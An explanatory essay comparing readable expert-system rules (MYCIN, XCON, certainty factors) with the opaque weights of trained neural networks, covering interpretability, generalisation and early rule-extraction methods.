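# Readable rules, unreadable weights: expert systems, neural networks and why deep networks generalise

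## Rules, weights and the two questions they raise

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying IF-THEN rules, which its builders write from what human specialists know. Such programs became established in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter about the medical program MYCIN and its descendants, calls the work of moving an expert's knowledge into a program "knowledge engineering". Because a person wrote every rule, the program can print the ones it applied, and a specialist who disagrees with a conclusion can look for the rule responsible. MYCIN's builders report in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that their medical experts could easily examine and criticise individual rules.

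An artificial neural network works from numbers instead of written rules. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Networks with many layers of units are called deep networks, and they now do most of what people mean by AI, from recognising images to writing text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. He writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his colleague Chris Olah.

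This difference raises two questions. What does a given trained network compute, in terms a person can use? And why does training so often produce a network that does well on examples outside its training set? Neither has a full answer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field but still describe present understanding as "primitive" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

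### One decision in two forms

Suppose an alarm system receives three yes-or-no signals: A from a smoke detector, B from a heat sensor and C from a carbon monoxide sensor. An engineer might write the rule

IF A and (B or C) THEN alert.

A single unit can make the same decision. It adds up the weights of the signals that are present and outputs 1 (alert) if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt developed this kind of unit, the perceptron, in the 1950s and 1960s. Give A a weight of 2, B and C a weight of 1 each, and set the threshold at 2.5. Three signals allow eight cases:

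| Signals present | Weighted sum | Sum above 2.5? | Rule gives alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no |
| B | 1 | no | no |
| C | 1 | no | no |
| A | 2 | no | no |
| B, C | 2 | no | no |
| A, B | 3 | yes | yes |
| A, C | 3 | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | 4 | yes | yes |

The unit and the rule agree in every possible case. Someone who had only the four numbers could work out the rule by seeing that A alone is not enough, B and C together are not enough without A, and A with either B or C is enough.

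Even here, no single number means much on its own. If the threshold drops to 1.5 and the weights stay the same, the unit computes a different rule, "A or (B and C)". Very different weights of 5, 2 and 2, with a threshold of 6, compute the original rule. LibreTexts' *Perceptrons* gives an everyday example, a decision about going to a cheese festival, with a weight of 6 for good weather and 2 each for company and nearby public transport. At a threshold of 5 only the weather matters, while at 3 company and transport together are also enough.

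### Why the reading fails at scale

The units in a neural network form layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, the second takes in the outputs of the first, and so on up to the last layer, which gives the answer. A unit's output on a particular input is called its activation.

Stacked units can do anything that rules can. As LibreTexts shows, a unit with two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a threshold of −3 outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. This unit is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logical circuit from NAND gates alone. So an engineer with enough time could turn an expert system's whole rulebook into a network, and would know what each unit was for.

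Nobody builds trained networks this way. The inputs to the alarm unit have names, "smoke" and "heat". The inputs to a unit in the ninth layer of a trained network are the activations of units in the eighth, which nobody named and which depend on units in the seventh. A weight of 2 on such an input counts it twice as heavily as a weight of 1 would, but the reader doesn't know what the input represents. Checking every possible case is also impractical. Thirty yes-or-no signals already allow more than a billion combinations, and one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.

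*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The gradient of the loss states, for every weight at once, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

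new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy case with one weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 1)², so that the best value is 1. Start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope there is −2, and the first step takes the weight to 0.2. The slope is now −1.6, and the second step takes it to 0.36. A real network does this for all its weights together, often billions of them. A method called backpropagation works out the slopes by tracing the error backwards from the output, and most training estimates them from a small random batch of examples at each step (hence "stochastic" gradient descent).

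This would work poorly on the alarm unit. Raising A's weight from 2 to 2.1 changes none of the eight outputs, so the error doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the weight. Modern networks use units whose output changes gradually with the weighted sum.

Simon and colleagues point out that a network's architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that a researcher can record every weight and activation during training. Yet *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that even designers with full access to the process may not understand how their network learns. Someone who knows the rule for each step may still have very little idea what a million steps will produce.

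### Old examples and new ones

The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The important measure in use is the chance that it gets a new example wrong, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the true risk in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because that would require knowing every example the network might encounter and how often each occurs. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and use the error on this test set as an estimate.

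The generalisation gap is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. A network that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. A small gap doesn't make a network useful, since one that is wrong 40% of the time on both has no gap at all. A large gap with a low training error is the classic sign of overfitting, which means the learner has fitted accidental details of its training examples as well as whatever pattern they share. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training example with its answer and returns "no alert" for everything else. Its training error is zero, as long as no two identical examples carry different answers, but it misses every case outside the table that should raise an alert.

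Good performance on new examples needs explaining because the training data never settle the matter alone. Go back to the alarm and suppose that the training set contains six of the eight cases, leaving out "A and C" and "all three". Four different rules fit those six cases perfectly:

- A and (B or C)
- A and B
- A and B but not C
- A and exactly one of B and C

The four solutions disagree only about cases nobody has seen. A single unit cannot compute the last one, because if adding B to A pushes the sum over the threshold, and adding C to A does too, then adding both must also do so. The other three all fit the data, so something else must determine which one the unit learns. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit equally well. The shape of the network supplies part of this bias, and the training procedure may supply more. The choice of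 solution is harder to explain in deep networks, because they can fit almost anything. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that image networks which do well on new pictures can also fit randomly assigned labels.

All of this rests on the standard theory's assumption that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one at issue in the puzzle about deep networks. It does matter in practice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *lower* risk. This was correct in the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, and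 fewer of them died. A test set drawn from the same records would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less treatment, and the pattern would disappear. Researchers call such a difference between training data and conditions of use a distribution shift.

### Opacity and generalisation

Opacity here means having every number in a system without knowing, in terms a person can use, what it computes and why. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for information that someone can't access, which is how Simon and colleagues can say that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity and not opacity. Opacity in the broader sense is a separate problem from generalisation, though the two are easily confused, and either could be solved without the other.

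The table gives a complete account of what the alarm unit does, but it doesn't show whether an alert is the right response to smoke and heat. And if gradient descent had found the weights from the six training cases, we could not tell from the table why it arrived at "A and (B or C)" rather than "A and B". The question about generalisation is why a training procedure repeatedly produces good networks, from different random starts and on different data, and a complete reading of one network doesn't answer it.

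A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. Classical bounds apply to every network in a given class, so using one doesn't require examining how any particular network works. Conversely, then, if such a bound gave useful numbers for today's networks, a hospital could know that its system would err on at most 3% of new patients similar to those in its training data, and still not know what the system was computing.

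Philosophers draw a similar distinction between opacity about what a trained model has learned and opacity about how it learned it. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who report the distinction, place generalisation closer to the latter and treat it as worth studying for its own sake. They also cite a stronger claim by Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, that nobody can understand deep learning models without understanding generalisation. Progress on one question may well help with the other, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, because the trained network is a direct product of the learning process.

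Researchers disagree about how open the question of generalisation still is. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces much of the supposedly strange behaviour with simple linear models and argues that decades-old frameworks can explain it. A year later, Sterkenburg and colleagues find that the popular explanations rely on a preference for "simple" solutions, and that no theorem connects this preference to good performance on new data.

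### What it would mean to understand a network

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. The owner may keep it secret, the person looking may not know how to read code, or the computation, spread over a great many dimensions, may not match the way people reason. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its weights, and schools can teach programming, but neither helps with the mismatch. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes the same point about trained networks, where people can inspect the values of the weights but cannot take them in as a whole.

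Lipton asks what people want when they ask for an "interpretable" model. Some want transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works. Others would accept a post-hoc explanation, a useful account produced afterwards that need not describe the mechanism. He divides transparency into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Its training is *algorithmically transparent* if one can prove things about it, for instance that it will always converge to a single solution, which can be proved for linear models but not for deep networks.

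The alarm unit is simulatable, but a network with a billion weights is not, because at one multiplication per second a person would need about 32 years to compute a single output. Lipton argues that rules are not automatically easier to simulate, since an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to take in than a compact network. A long rulebook is still partly decomposable, because a reader can understand one rule at a time. Lipton is also wary of post-hoc explanations, which can be plausible but misleading. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the output.

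"Understanding" a system can therefore mean at least three things. One is following each step. Another is predicting what the system will do with new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues base their definition on this second sense, and define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Following each step doesn't guarantee the ability to predict, since a person who spent 32 years on the arithmetic for one picture would have to start again for the next.

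The third is knowing the reason behind a step, which readable rules don't guarantee. A doctor could see "asthma lowers the risk" in the pneumonia model, follow the calculation exactly and predict the output for any patient, without learning that treatment had kept the asthma patients alive. Expert systems had the same weakness. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the links between findings and diagnoses in a medical rule condense an underlying model of the disease, and that only this model can justify them.

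## The 1970s and 1980s: the reasons expert systems gave and what those reasons left out

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections, first bacteria in the blood and then meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics for these patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to reason from incomplete and uncertain evidence. It had 200 rules in 1975 and later grew to about 500, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book about the project.

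### One rule and one consultation

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, illustrate the system with Rule 009. In slightly shortened English it is:

IF the organism is gram-negative and is a coccus, THEN conclude that it is *Neisseria* (0.8).

The gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a group that includes a common cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that an expert used to indicate how much the evidence should strengthen or weaken belief in the conclusion. A factor of 0.8 means that belief should rise a good deal from its previous level, not that the conclusion has an 80% probability of being true.

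MYCIN's programmers put its rules together from a library of 60 LISP building blocks. Each block had an English template, so MYCIN could turn any rule into a readable sentence without anyone writing a separate explanation for it.

MYCIN worked from goals back to questions, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tried them one by one. Rule 009 depends on the gram stain, so finding the gram stain became a new goal. No rule could establish it, so MYCIN asked the doctor. Other conditions, such as the organism's family, had their own rules, whose conditions became further goals.

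In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and listed the facts already established, that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative", meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. It then printed Rule 037, under which these facts are evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, if the infection did not start in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN gave the higher-level reason, that Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity.

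The doctor could also type HOW to trace a finding back to its source. For the oxygen finding, this brought up Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". For the gram stain, it returned "You said so", with the number of the question where the doctor had entered it.

MYCIN drew these answers from a record it kept as it ran. The record was a tree of goals that showed which rules the program had tried for each goal, whether each rule had succeeded, and which goals had led to others. MYCIN moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW.

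### Adding up uncertain evidence

Because a rule's conditions are often uncertain themselves, MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's own factor. In the consultation above, "facultative" had a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor was sure of the other facts and answered that the infection had started outside hospital, Rule 037 would give the Enterobacteriaceae a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

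When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them like this:

combined factor = *x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

The second rule adds a share of the remaining distance to full certainty, so factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, in either order. The total can never exceed 1, but it gets close quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each combine to give 0.97.

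MYCIN used another formula when rules conflicted. At first it combined the evidence on each side separately and subtracted the opposition from the support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how eight or nine favourable rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then pull it down to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything under 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel all the favourable ones. From about 1977 the team divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two amounts. In this example, dividing 0.199 by 0.2 leaves the conclusion with a factor of more than 0.99.

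### How good was the advice?

In 1979 the team published a blinded test of MYCIN's prescriptions. Yu, Fagan and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that a physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each case.

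Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They marked each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
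|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The judges disagreed so much among themselves that 65% was not a poor score. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin, but the other four judges wanted chloramphenicol as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the study is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as specialists but weak evidence that it prescribed better. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The judges saw only prescriptions, so their ratings do not measure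 the quality of MYCIN's explanations.

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, attributes this mostly to practical problems. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A session could take half an hour or an hour when the machine was busy. Two of the project's infection specialists were also leaving Stanford, and the computer scientists had become more interested in correcting the design's faults in a new system. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, partly because a new generation of antibiotics had changed how doctors treated several common infections.

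The doctors whom the MYCIN team surveyed in 1980 ranked a program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for medical advice systems. MYCIN had that ability, so a lack of explanations was not the obstacle to its adoption.

### What the trace left out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, discovered how limited the explanations were when he tried to teach with GUIDON, a program meant to tutor medical students using MYCIN's rules. He described the problems in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* and in a later edited version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

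His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could apply and display this rule, but the program didn't contain the reasons for it: tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and people mind having blackened teeth. MYCIN didn't need these reasons to give the right advice in ordinary cases. But if an infection might kill the child, stained teeth matter much less, and a doctor who knows the reasons can see that they should break the rule.

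When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, they very often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally took. The chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child, so a practising doctor has no need to go through it each time. The builders had therefore not simply neglected to write down reasons that doctors were using.

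The other missing part was the strategy for asking questions. Rule 535 concerns bacterial meningitis in alcoholics, and its last two conditions are that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but in MYCIN it determined which questions the program asked first and whether it asked some of them at all. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a young child is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguishes this condition, which guides the questioning, from medical evidence about the cause of the infection.

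The order of the rules also mattered, and it often had no medical rationale. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so Rule 535 on alcoholism came before Rule 543 on steroids. A doctor who typed WHY at the question about alcohol would see Rule 535, which correctly explained how the program would use the answer. MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first, but it had no way to report this.

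### Putting the reasons back

Clancey addressed the problem of strategy with NEOMYCIN, which stored medical knowledge separately from the plan for using it. The plan used general rules that mentioned no particular disease. One rule directed the program to pursue unusual causes if there were any. It came after a rule about common causes, and the designers marked that order as deliberate. A separate classification of diseases supplied the specific causes. For bacterial meningitis, it listed *Listeria* and several other organisms as unusual causes. This arrangement lets a program cite a general principle for the order of its questions.

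To supply the missing justifications, Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of Rule 535 was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance to them. The reader still had to know that the organism in question lives in healthy people's throats and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

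Clancey considered writing the rules at this deeper level from the start and decided it would make for bad diagnosis. A doctor can rarely observe how an organism entered the body, and usually infers it from the diagnosis afterwards. Experts use causal knowledge when they are stuck or to check that everything fits. For ordinary cases, they rely on direct associations between findings and diseases.

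William Swartout's XPLAIN, which Wallis and Shortliffe describe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, took a more radical approach. Swartout had a "writer" program construct an advice program for setting doses of the heart drug digitalis. The writer drew on a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles, and recorded how it used them. XPLAIN could then explain its advice by going back to the decisions behind the code. Applied to tetracycline, the method would derive the rule about children under eight from the principle that doctors should avoid drugs with harmful side effects and the fact that tetracycline stains growing teeth.

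This difference affects whether an explanation is faithful. If someone attaches a paragraph about teeth to MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the program can print it but doesn't use it in its reasoning, so the paragraph could be wrong without affecting any prescription. XPLAIN explains a program using the facts and principles from which it generated that program, though these could still be wrong about medicine.

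Clancey gives an example of a justification that is useful without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it is still a useful memory aid. Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008), cites research from 1995 in which justifications improved users' attitudes to a system's advice more than other kinds of explanation did. That is a reason to provide justifications, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

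Explanations also have to stop somewhere. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted the detail to the user's expertise. For a near-beginner, it explained that an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones by raising calcium in the blood. On request, it filled in the steps through bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. For links that the builders had chosen not to break down further, it could only print a short prewritten text. Clancey makes the same observation about tetracycline, where a full explanation would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds.

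### Thousands of rules

MYCIN was small, and the best-known large expert system is R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's machines as lists of parts. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories used the program regularly from January 1980.

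R1/XCON was a commercial success. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives figures of 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year.

But DEC kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed annually, and considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become harder and harder to modify, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

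Part of the difficulty is that rules affect one another, so an engineer can fully understand each rule and still be surprised by what they do together. XCON reasoned forwards, building up a configuration in a shared working memory, and a rule applied whenever its conditions matched what was there. One rule might add a second cabinet when the first was full. If an engineer then wrote a new rule for a larger disk drive, the cabinet rule would start to apply to orders it had never affected before, even though nobody had changed it.

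The same thing could happen in MYCIN through the arithmetic. Two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* a factor of 0.1 would bring it to 0.19, just under the 0.2 an organism needed to join MYCIN's list of organisms to consider. A third such rule would raise the total to 0.27 and put *Streptococcus* on that list. The result also depended on how an author wrote the rules. Suppose that any one of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5, and that a patient has all three. A single rule with "or" between the findings gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.875. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges the discrepancy but reports that it never caused enough trouble for the team to fix it.

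A reader can go through a long rulebook one rule at a time, but will learn less about the whole system from each rule than its plain English suggests. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* reports that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify. To turn the rules into NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group needed many hours with those authors to work out what the various conditions were for.

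### Getting knowledge in, and the edge of what is there

Writing the rules was slow. The Stanford team went through patient cases with the infection specialists Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stopping them to ask how they had reached each decision. The specialists answered in phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", which someone had to convert into conditions and numbers. The builders of expert systems came to call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Faster computers did little to relieve it, because the work was limited by the time of experts who could put their knowledge into words.

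*Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the 1984 book, concludes that a large body of rules has to grow gradually, because first attempts in a field like medicine will only be approximations. The work therefore never really ends, and it depends on particular people staying. Developers of neural networks avoid this problem, but they need a large set of examples instead.

The finished rules worked only within the area their authors had considered. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends MYCIN's method for problems in a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary can describe every case. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and could not diagnose a disease outside that list. Critics called systems "brittle" if they did well on familiar cases but failed abruptly on slightly different ones, often without warning the user.

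Clancey describes a real case that the rules could not have handled. Meningitis from the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Newspapers reported that freak winds had blown the organisms in from the valley. A doctor can make sense of this because only the route of exposure is new, but a rule that links the fungus to travel doesn't include the reason travel matters.

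Programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large practical problems on the computers of the time, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) in *Expert Systems*. Most of the systems people built relied instead on "canned" problem-solving tactics from experts. Leaving out the underlying principles made these programs practical, but it also left them with no other way to solve a problem when the tactics failed.

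MYCIN was fairly robust within its own area. The team gave it overlapping rules, so that if one laboratory result was missing or wrong, others would usually lead to the same conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that this overlap conflicted with the certainty factors' assumption that each piece of evidence is independent of the rest.

### What the numbers meant

That conflict is at the centre of the probabilistic criticism, which David Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, sets out most clearly. Start with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence *e* is if the hypothesis *h* is true with how probable it is if *h* is false:

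λ = p(*e* | *h*) / p(*e* | not *h*).

If λ is 10, the evidence is ten times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Heckerman shows that a positive certainty factor can be read as (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2 and a factor of 0.9 to λ = 10. Probability theory lets us multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The product is 20, which converts back to 19/20, or 0.95, the same value MYCIN's formula gave for 0.5 and 0.9.

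The formula is correct when the evidence is independent in this sense, but Heckerman argues that in most real problems it isn't. His example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report alone deserves a factor of 0.5, the formula gives 0.875 for the three together. It gives the same result even if all three relied on one source, in which case they are worth little more than a single report.

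His other example involves a burglar alarm that an earthquake can set off. One rule takes the alarm as strong evidence of a burglary, and another takes an earthquake as evidence that the alarm has sounded. Suppose the owner, whose neighbours have already phoned about the alarm, hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The rules increase belief that the alarm has sounded, and therefore belief in a burglary. But a sensible person would become *less* worried about burglars, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against burglary doesn't help, since it would also apply when nobody had reported an alarm. Getting every case right would require a separate rule for each combination of observations.

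Heckerman traces the problem to an assumption carried over from logic, that a rule applies regardless of how we learned its premise or what else we know. This holds for a rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they never meet", but not for uncertain rules. For example, whether the alarm is evidence of burglary depends on what set it off. This undermines the idea that a specialist can check a rule by reading it alone, because a reasonable rule can still give bad results when combined with others.

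MYCIN's builders knew about much of this early on. Barclay Adams published a formal critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, in 1976, and Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's main designers, had already made several of the same points in an internal memo by January of that year. The builders kept the scheme because MYCIN was prescribing well and the medical experts could not supply the additional numbers needed for a proper probability calculation. The team's tests also indicated that the program's decisions were not sensitive to exact values, so it mattered little whether an author chose 0.7 or 0.8. It helped that MYCIN recommended treatment for all the likely organisms rather than having to pick one. This is a fair defence of MYCIN's performance, but it doesn't extend to programs that used the same formulas in other fields.

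*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) showed that the formulas for combining certainty factors were inconsistent with their original definition. The MYCIN team had already admitted in *Major Lessons from This Work* that its theoretical justification was "flawed". Shortliffe later joined Heckerman in recommending belief networks as a replacement, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. Belief networks are diagrams that show which facts depend directly on which others and attach probabilities to those links.

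For someone reading a MYCIN explanation, the more immediate problem was that the numbers had no single meaning. The rule about burn patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so its factor combines how likely the organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* adds that some factors also reflected how confident the author was in the rule. A doctor who saw "(0.4)" on the screen could not tell how much of it came from likelihood, danger or the author's confidence.

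### What the rules did provide

Still, somebody had written down each of these numbers. MYCIN's rules had space for the author's name, a justification and references to the medical literature, although the program could only print the justification. When Clancey wanted to know why a rule included a puzzling condition, he could ask the people who had put it there, and after hours of work he got answers. Nobody can do the same for a weight in a trained neural network, because no person chose it for a reason.

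The rules also made it possible to correct specific pieces of the program's reasoning. Suppose a specialist thinks MYCIN concludes too readily that an organism is "facultative". The specialist can type HOW to find Rule 027, then lower its certainty factor from 0.8 or add a condition. Because the rules interact, the team would then have to rerun old cases to see what else had changed. But the specialist can identify the particular sentence they disagree with, written in medical language, and change it without touching the rest of the program.

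The trace was a record of the computation. If MYCIN listed Rule 037 as a step towards its conclusion, then that rule had run and had contributed to the conclusion. However, Scott and colleagues note that the routines for answering questions did not read the code that selected and ran the rules. Programmers had built their own understanding of that code into the routines, so a later change to one without the other could have made some explanations false. Keeping the two consistent was ordinary software maintenance, and a programmer could check them by comparing two pieces of readable code. Researchers need experiments to determine whether the rules they later tried to extract from trained networks, or the reasoning that language models now write out in words, describe the actual computation.

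## 1986 to 2019: attempts to draw rules and explanations out of trained networks

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, made backpropagation widely known. Its main claim was that hidden units, the units between the input and the output, learn to detect features that help with the task without anyone specifying those features. They learn this as training adjusts all the weights in the network. A developer who had enough examples with correct answers could therefore avoid the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

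The disadvantage was that a trained network had no rules to print. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons why the weights are so hard to read. Even the small networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of them. The effect of one input usually depends on the values of others. And a property meaningful to a specialist often corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

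In 1988 Stephen Gallant tried to keep the advantages of both approaches by proposing "connectionist" expert systems, which used a trained network in place of a rulebook. His program could ask the user for missing facts. To justify a conclusion, it composed a rule by listing the known inputs, starting with the heaviest weights, until they settled the output regardless of the other inputs. For the alarm unit, A and B together bring the sum to 3, which is above the threshold of 2.5, so C makes no difference and the program could print "IF A and B THEN alert". Such a rule explains only one decision, and other researchers wanted rules for the whole network.

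### Turning weights into rules

Craven illustrates the task with a single unit that has five yes-or-no inputs. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules cover every case in which it does:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

In the second rule, x1 and x2 contribute 10, and the only input that could pull the sum down is absent, so the values of x3 and x4 don't matter. The three rules can be written as one: x1, and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5}. A condition of this form is called M-of-N.

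Finding such rules by brute force soon becomes impossible. Each input can appear in a rule, appear with a "not" or be left out, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. An early method by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule. It still produced more than 400 rules for one of a medical network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

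Towell and Shavlik made the problem easier by starting from a network people could already read. Their system, KBANN, turned written rules into a network. Each conclusion in the rules became a unit, with large weights on the links the rules specified and very small weights on extra links, added in case the rules were incomplete. Backpropagation then corrected the weights using examples.

One of their tests was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start reading a gene. They had 53 promoters, 53 other sequences and 14 rules taken from the biological literature. The rules required exact matches and classified every sequence as a non-promoter, which was correct for half of them.

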